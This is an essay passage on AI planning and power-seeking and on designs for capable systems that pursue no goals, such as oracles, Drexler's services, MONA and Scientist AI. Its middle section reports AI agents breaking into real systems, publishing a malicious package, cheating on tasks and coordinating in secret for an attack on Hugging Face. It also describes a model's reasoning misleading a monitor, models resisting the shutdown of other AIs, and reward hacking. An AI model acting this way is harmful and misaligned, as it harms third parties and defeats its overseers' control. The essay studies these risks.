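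A little concern for people may not be enough if the goal is large. If the same agent supplied a million households, staying on would save 40,000 breakfasts, and a fixed penalty of a tenth of a breakfast would make no difference. An agent needs either a goal with limits or a concern for people that grows with what is at stake. Thorstad doubts that developers will build agents that lack both. His arguments show that the premise is poorly supported, but not that it is false.

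### Whose goal it is, and how long it lasts

Planning helps an agent reach its goals but doesn't determine what those goals are. A chess program, for example, plans well but has no aim that outlasts the game. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, Carlsmith (2025) accordingly lists motivation over long periods as a separate requirement from the ability to plan, along with incentives that make seeking power the best choice. Carlsmith expects developers to produce the motivation and planning ability by default, but thinks the incentives depend on how easily an AI could take over and how well people control it.

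Short-term goals give weaker reasons to gather resources. Grace observes that someone who cares only about winning their current timed chess game shouldn't spend the time raising money for chess lessons. Suppose an agent earns one point an hour, and could stop for ten hours to get access to a second computer that would double its rate. It should never do this on an eight-hour task. On a 20-hour task it would break even, and on a 100-hour task it would earn 180 points instead of 100. But if the agent can't do the task at all without the extra access, even a goal that lasts one afternoon is a reason to seek it.

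A goal could also last because the agent protects it. The household agent might resist having its instructions changed from milk to juice, because it would then stop ordering milk. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to protect its goal. They argue that an agent that has changed its goal no longer has the old one, so it isn't failing to do what its goal requires. That may be true of an agent that drops a goal by itself. But if Anna plans to change the instructions tomorrow, the agent still has today's goal when it decides whether to let her.

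The argument that an AI might take over the world therefore depends on more than its ability to plan. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, also by Carlsmith, counts an AI as seeking a takeover only if it chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will lead to one. That requires a goal large and lasting enough to make a takeover worthwhile. Smaller harms require only an AI that can plan and a task, which someone else can give it.

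### What AI agents did in 2026

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a piece of text called a flag. They were told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left them connected.

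Claude Mythos 5 read that an employee of the fictional company regularly installed a software package that did not yet exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public library of Python software. It needed an account to publish the package, an email address to open the account, a phone number to get the email address, and money to get the phone number. It tried to find cryptocurrency and failed, then found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used a password that one of them leaked to get into a real security company's database.

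This resembles planning backward from a goal, and the model replaced one route with another in the way Arbital describes. But the model may have discovered each obstacle only on reaching it, as the cockatoos did with their locks.

Early on, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then decided that the internet was probably simulated. Other copies of the model, shown the same evidence one piece at a time, judged that 79 per cent of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly said that the systems were real in about 1 per cent of its steps. Anthropic also reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the upload, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of the reruns, up from 11 per cent. It still went ahead about 45 per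 cent of the time, as it had before. When told that the host was definitely on the public internet, it abandoned that route every time, though in 22 per cent of the reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

The model could also fail to follow a limit stated earlier in the task. It stopped 90 per cent of the time when a reminder to attack only the systems named in the task came immediately before its next step, but only 40 per cent when the reminder came three steps earlier.

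In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the cases known at the time closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models were reckless and that their reasoning was biased toward continuing, but it still found no sign of any goal beyond the assigned task. This is good evidence that an assigned goal can be enough to cause harm, and that knowing an action is wrong may not stop a model from taking it. It is not evidence that the models wanted power or had lasting goals of their own. The task also told them to attack something, which most tasks don't.

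A false belief about the internet can't explain every incident. The AI Incident Database records 19 unauthorised actions in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Many reportedly involved trying to trick real developers into accepting malicious code. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

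The nearest thing to shared subgoals appeared at OpenAI in July 2026, when agents that were supposed to work separately on security problems found a way to leave each other messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents took part and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had already worked out the answers by cheating, but thought the scoring program would check their method, so they attacked Hugging Face to learn more about the program. It made no such check, and the attack didn't improve their scores.

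OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access, information and passwords that might be useful to the group. METR found that some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. This looks very much like seeking power because power is useful for many purposes. But the agents were also imitating and following one another, and their training had sometimes rewarded cheating, so it is hard to tell how many had worked out for themselves that power would help. Some read the messages and refused to join the attack, one because it was "clearly unethical".

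### The same ability with different behaviour

Planning ability alone doesn't seem to determine how dangerous an agent is. If it did, equally good planners would be about equally dangerous. OpenAI found that its model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 from the same halfway point, giving one more exercises in accepting limits. That version averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst, while the released version averaged 4.1.

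Anthropic also built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. None of its released models, including Mythos 5, attacked, but a version of the older Claude Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained to cheat attacked in 38 per cent of runs. In a simulation of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 33 per cent for the newer Mythos 5.1. Simulations can mislead, because a model in one may correctly conclude that the situation isn't real. Still, these comparisons suggest that training and instructions greatly affect how dangerous a capable planner is.

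They also bear on whether people could stop one. OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor its agents' written reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic had less reassuring results with one of its monitors, which flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning persuaded it that nothing was real. When the reasoning was hidden, the monitor flagged about half. When Anthropic tested a different safeguard that blocks actions before they happen, Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again. The model did not get around the safeguard in any sophisticated way, but a better planner might.

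### Harm without a planning AI

Many dangers don't depend on an AI planning anything. A program trained to keep people watching videos could learn to recommend harmful ones by repeating whatever worked before. A hospital could give a patient the wrong dose because a model misread a scan. Someone who wants to poison a person could learn how from a system that only answers questions.

Planning can also make misuse worse, even when the AI has no harmful goal of its own. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes people who used Claude for spying. They supplied the goal, and Claude's ability to carry out long tasks made it more useful to them. Training a model to follow its user's wishes more faithfully would not have prevented this, because the users wanted to spy.

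## Proposals for general ability without the pursuit of goals

AI systems may be dangerous partly because they pursue goals, so researchers have proposed several designs for systems that would know a great deal without pursuing any. Each design removes a different part of the planning process, but that part often reappears elsewhere in the system or is supplied by the people and programs that use it.

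### Oracles and imitators

An *oracle* is an AI that only answers questions. Someone who asks it how to cure a disease gets a written answer, and people decide whether to act on it. The oracle doesn't carry out the plan itself, but it still needs a world model, and for a hard question it still has to search for an answer.

Training can also give an oracle an incentive to influence what people do with its answers. In an April 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who directs research at the non-profit LawZero, described an oracle trained to make as many good predictions as possible, now and in the future. Such an oracle might lie to people today to get more computing power for later predictions. It might also make the world simpler and easier to predict, for example by removing people from it.

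A system that imitates people does what a person would probably do, without choosing actions by their expected results. This should rule out strategies that no person would think of. But people plan and have drives, which an imitator may copy. Bengio points to experiments in which language models disobeyed instructions to protect other AIs from shutdown. Protecting another AI doesn't obviously help a model with its own task, but it resembles how people treat their own kind, so he suspects that the models learned it from human writing. That is plausible, though the experiments don't rule out other causes.

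Mowshowitz's point that predicting people requires modelling their goals also applies to imitators. Scott Alexander gives an extreme case on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. If an infinitely good version of GPT-3 read a description of today's world and the opening of a story about a malevolent superintelligence, it would correctly work out every move the superintelligence would make.

A system that faithfully imitates human writing might not be much help in curing a disease that has no known cure. It would have no correct paper to imitate, and many papers that announce a cure are wrong, so it might well write a convincing but wrong one. To write a correct paper, it would have to find a cure, which would require the goal-directed search that imitation was meant to avoid.

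### Separate services and short deadlines

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that a large set of AI services could together provide general ability without a single general agent. Each service would do a bounded task with limited time and resources. One might predict the shapes of proteins, another design molecules and a third plan clinical trials. When people needed a new service, existing ones would help them develop it.

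Alexander notes that this view has a lot of historical support. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat the best chess players might prefer to give up chess for philosophy, but chess programs became superhuman and still only play chess.

In Drexler's design, no single system plans across domains. Someone still has to decide that the disease needs a molecule, that the molecule needs a trial, and which service should do what. People can make this plan themselves, but if they build a service to make it, that service is the general planner they were trying to avoid. Boundaries between services can also fail, as they did when OpenAI's supposedly separate agents found a way to leave each other messages. Since 2019, companies have mostly used one general model for translation, programming and research rather than separate services, although they often run it on a single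 task with a fixed budget, as Drexler recommended.

An agent limited to short-term outcomes doesn't choose actions for their distant results. This gives it less reason to gather power, and an agent that cares only about the very next state may not even need a world model. But the scores assigned to short-term outcomes can still reflect distant results. Anna could post her letter by looking only one step ahead if someone gave her a table showing how many minutes remain, from each situation, until the letter is posted. Whoever made the table would already have done the planning.

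In 2025 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a method called MONA that deliberately uses a score like this. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning a reward if the program passed. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write easy tests. MONA rewarded the first step only for how useful an overseer expected the tests to be, regardless of what happened afterwards, so the model no longer gained by writing easy tests. The agent's foresight comes from the overseer's judgements and is limited by them. Replacing the human overseer with another AI raises the question of how that AI works out what will be useful.

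### A planner that doesn't want anything

Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, discussed such designs with Yudkowsky in an online chat in September 2021. Ngo suggested that systems trained mainly to predict would lack much of the machinery people use to pursue goals, so AI might understand the world better than people do while being much less of an agent. For example, he expected that a system trained to prove theorems could far surpass human mathematicians without any goals in the outside world.

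Yudkowsky replied that every AI output has effects in the world, whether or not programmers call the task an intellectual problem. He also thought Ngo was underestimating how much different abilities have in common. He argued that a system that learns to drive red cars very well will also be able to drive blue ones. People prove theorems with brains that evolved for tasks such as chipping handaxes and dealing with other people, so he expected deep mathematical ability to carry over to those tasks. Ngo offered GPT-3 as a counterexample, since it could do some reasoning without being much of an agent. Yudkowsky answered that GPT-3 relied on a huge number of memorised shallow patterns. He allowed that a shallow system might prove one hard theorem, such as the ABC conjecture, with enough memory and search.

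The evidence since then is mixed. OpenAI's systems solved the Navier–Stokes problem without, as far as anyone has reported, pursuing anything else, which is roughly what Ngo expected. But these systems were agents, and two months earlier other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face. General problem-solving skill seems to transfer from mathematics to computer attacks, much as Yudkowsky's comparison with the cars suggests.

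Ngo then asked about a narrower case, in an exchange that Alexander quotes at length. Suppose a system takes a situation and a goal, and outputs a plan for getting from one to the other. The situation might be fictional. In Alexander's example, the system is asked for a plan to defeat Voldemort in the world of Harry Potter. The plan would work if someone there followed it, but the system isn't trying to defeat anyone. Ngo thought this was different from an agent that directly tries to reach goals in its actual situation.

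Yudkowsky agreed that such a system was possible in principle and would be somewhat less dangerous. But he doubted that training on imaginary problems would reliably produce a system that cared only about imaginary problems, since natural selection didn't produce animals that explicitly aim to spread their genes. He also argued that if someone described the real world to the same system, without changing it, it would produce dangerous plans for the real world without having gained any new desire. He concluded that the danger lay in "the structure of planning" and not, as people had thought, in caring about reality.

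Ngo next suggested training the planner to output only the broad outlines of its plans. He thought a plan might have one component that cooperates with the people who carry it out and another that works against them. He agreed the two weren't separable but expected one could be much larger than the other. Yudkowsky compared this to brewing a potion and hoping to keep only the good part.

Nate Soares, the moderator, raised an objection he expected from readers, that the planner only describes plans while the dangerous agent carries them out. Yudkowsky agreed that the difference was real, but said the planner was "only one line of outer shell command away" from being the dangerous agent. He meant that a tiny program could pass the plans to something that acts on them.

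Yudkowsky's argument shows that a plan can be dangerous to follow even if its author wants nothing. Wanting the outcome still makes a difference, because a system that wants an outcome also has a reason to influence which plan people choose.

### Asking for a cure

Suppose researchers ask a question-answering system for a plan to cure a disease. If doctors already know the cure, the system can recall it. Otherwise it has to predict what possible treatments would do in the body and work out what each would require, such as a molecule that blocks a harmful protein, a way to manufacture it, volunteers for trials, and money. It may search backward from the cure or forward from known drugs, but either way it has to compare plans by their predicted results. So a system with no wish to cure anyone still has to do nearly all the planning.

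The researchers choose the goal, but "cure the disease" leaves most of the criteria open, such as how much risk volunteers may take, whether they must know about it, and whether a drug that only keeps the symptoms away counts as a cure. Unless the researchers settle these questions in advance, the system has to settle them using what it learned in training. If the score doesn't include a plan's effect on volunteers, the system will ignore that effect when it ranks plans.

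Now suppose the system considers three answers, with these chances of success:

| Answer | Plan works if people follow it | People follow it | Answer leads to a cure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trials | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| Risky trials, with the risks explained | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Risky trials, with the risks concealed | 80% | 90% | 72% |

Ngo's planner ranks answers by the first column of figures. It ranks risky trials highest, which supports Yudkowsky's point that the plan itself can be the problem, but concealing the risks does not improve an answer's rank. A system that pursues the cure ranks answers by the last column, so it conceals the risks. Training can push a system from one ranking to the other. If developers reward answers that people accepted or that led to cures, they reward concealment whenever it works.

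Human review removes the steps that reviewers can recognise as harmful. Suppose reviewers catch 95 per cent of harmful plans, and the system's ten highest-scoring plans all take dangerous shortcuts. If the reviewers reject each harmful plan they catch and ask for the next, the chance that they approve one of the ten is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. They would do better to stop after the first few rejections and change the scoring criteria.

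Reviewers also can't reject a plan because of a danger they don't understand. Alexander gives the example of a design for tiny machines that its human readers can't understand. A cure is easier to check than most ambitious plans, because doctors can test a drug on cells, then animals, then a few volunteers. These tests reveal many dangers that nobody could find by reading the plan, but not a side effect that takes twenty years to appear.

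### Why tools become agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that people would soon turn tool AIs into agents, partly for economic reasons. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and an AI takes a minute to work out each one. If a person needs another ten minutes to check and carry out each step, the task takes more than 18 hours instead of 1 hour and 40 minutes. A company that lets its AI act can undercut one that doesn't, and in a business like share trading, an answer may be worthless by the time a person approves it.

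Gwern also argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools, because an agent can choose its own data and experiments, while a tool has to learn from whatever people give it. Yudkowsky and Soares later gave much the same reason for saying that good prediction requires steering.

The economic argument has held up well. GitHub Copilot, released in 2021, suggested lines of code for the programmer to accept or reject. In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and OpenAI released a similar agent three months later. During 2025 both companies began selling agents that edit and test whole programs. Fortune (2026) quotes Bengio as saying in Davos in 2025 that agents were where companies could "make the fast buck", and as calling the pressure to automate work and reduce costs "irresistible".

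The argument about intelligence also has some support, because models became much better at hard problems once they could learn from their own attempts. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, recalled that a year or two earlier, very knowledgeable models had still struggled to navigate a web page. Bengio replied that a predictor could learn practical skills from records of what other agents did and what happened next. It could also estimate which experiment would be most informative and leave people or another program to run it. This would narrow the gap, but having to wait for someone to run each experiment would bring back the economic pressure.

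People have not handed everything to agents, and OpenAI's researchers still rarely use them for high-level planning. Gwern's argument is also about what companies will prefer to build, not what is possible. A government or a non-profit could pay for a general system that doesn't act, even if that system is less profitable.

### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues proposed a system of this kind, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They describe agency in terms of intelligence, goal-directedness and *affordances*, which are the actions open to a system. They argue that an AI needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, so people could keep the intelligence and limit the other two.

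The core of the design is a predictor that takes a statement and estimates the probability that it is true. Its training data labels most sentences as things that somebody said. If many people write that the Earth is flat, the predictor has to explain why they wrote it. It compares the possibility that the Earth is flat with other explanations, such as that the writers belong to a group with a shared false belief. Users can then ask about the Earth itself, whereas an ordinary language model learns mainly what people would say about it.

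Training uses only a fixed set of past data and never rewards the predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. Unlike Bengio's imagined oracle, this predictor would not get a better score by making the world simpler. The design therefore keeps the world model and removes the preference for some outcomes over others.

A separate program controls how the predictions are used. Before releasing an answer, it uses the predictor to estimate the probability of harm with and without that answer. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the natural logarithm of the odds of harm by more than a limit, which people have to choose. With a limit of 1, for example, the program would withhold an answer that raised the chance of harm from 1 to 3 per cent, because the odds would roughly triple and their logarithm would rise by about 1.1.

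Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, prove a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor despite this check:

probability ≤ C × R

To find R, one takes all the predictors that random initial settings could produce and groups them by how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. If C is a billion, the bound is 1, which is no guarantee.

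Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny, because a predictor could cause a disaster only by underestimating harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They expect C to be small because training never rewards such coordination, so it could arise only by accident. Their proof assumes that C is limited but doesn't establish its size. Yudkowsky's argument suggests that C might be larger than expected, because a predictor that forecasts planners well may contain much of what it takes to plan. Still, the predictor would also have to use this ability to distort its own answers, which the training objective penalises. Bengio and colleagues' argument gives reason to think hidden goals are less likely here than in a system that learned from the effects of its answers, but nobody has measured how much less likely.

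The paper states that the guarantee also excludes misuse, honest mistakes and interactions between several predictors, and covers only harms that the training data gives reason to expect. It lists requirements for labelling the data but provides no finished method.

The need to choose between outcomes returns when making a prediction can cause it to come true. If voters trust the system enough, whichever candidate it names will win, so either answer would be correct. The surrounding program has to pick one, using criteria that people have written and can inspect.

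LawZero's next step is to build an agent, which brings planning back more completely. The program would use the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, then take the best one. This is very close to Yudkowsky's one line of outer shell command. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the world is demanding agents, and that the same kind of mathematics can make them safe if developers train the part that chooses actions together with the part that checks for harm. Otherwise, a clever chooser could find actions that the checker wrongly approves. The 2026 paper's guarantee does not cover agents built on the predictor, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes them as current research.

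Scientist AI is still mostly theoretical, but its funding is growing. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that LawZero had about 40 staff in July 2026 and wanted first to build a guardrail for other companies' models. In September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* says that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

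The one experiment on LawZero's *Research* page found that existing language models with 8 to 32 billion weights can often tell which sentence they were reading when researchers disturbed their activations. It did not test Scientist AI training. Bengio hopes to show, by training small models from scratch and further training existing ones, that this method makes models more honest without making them less capable. But the mathematical guarantee requires training from scratch, and he expects that the first, "scrappy" guardrail probably won't meet all the guarantee's conditions.
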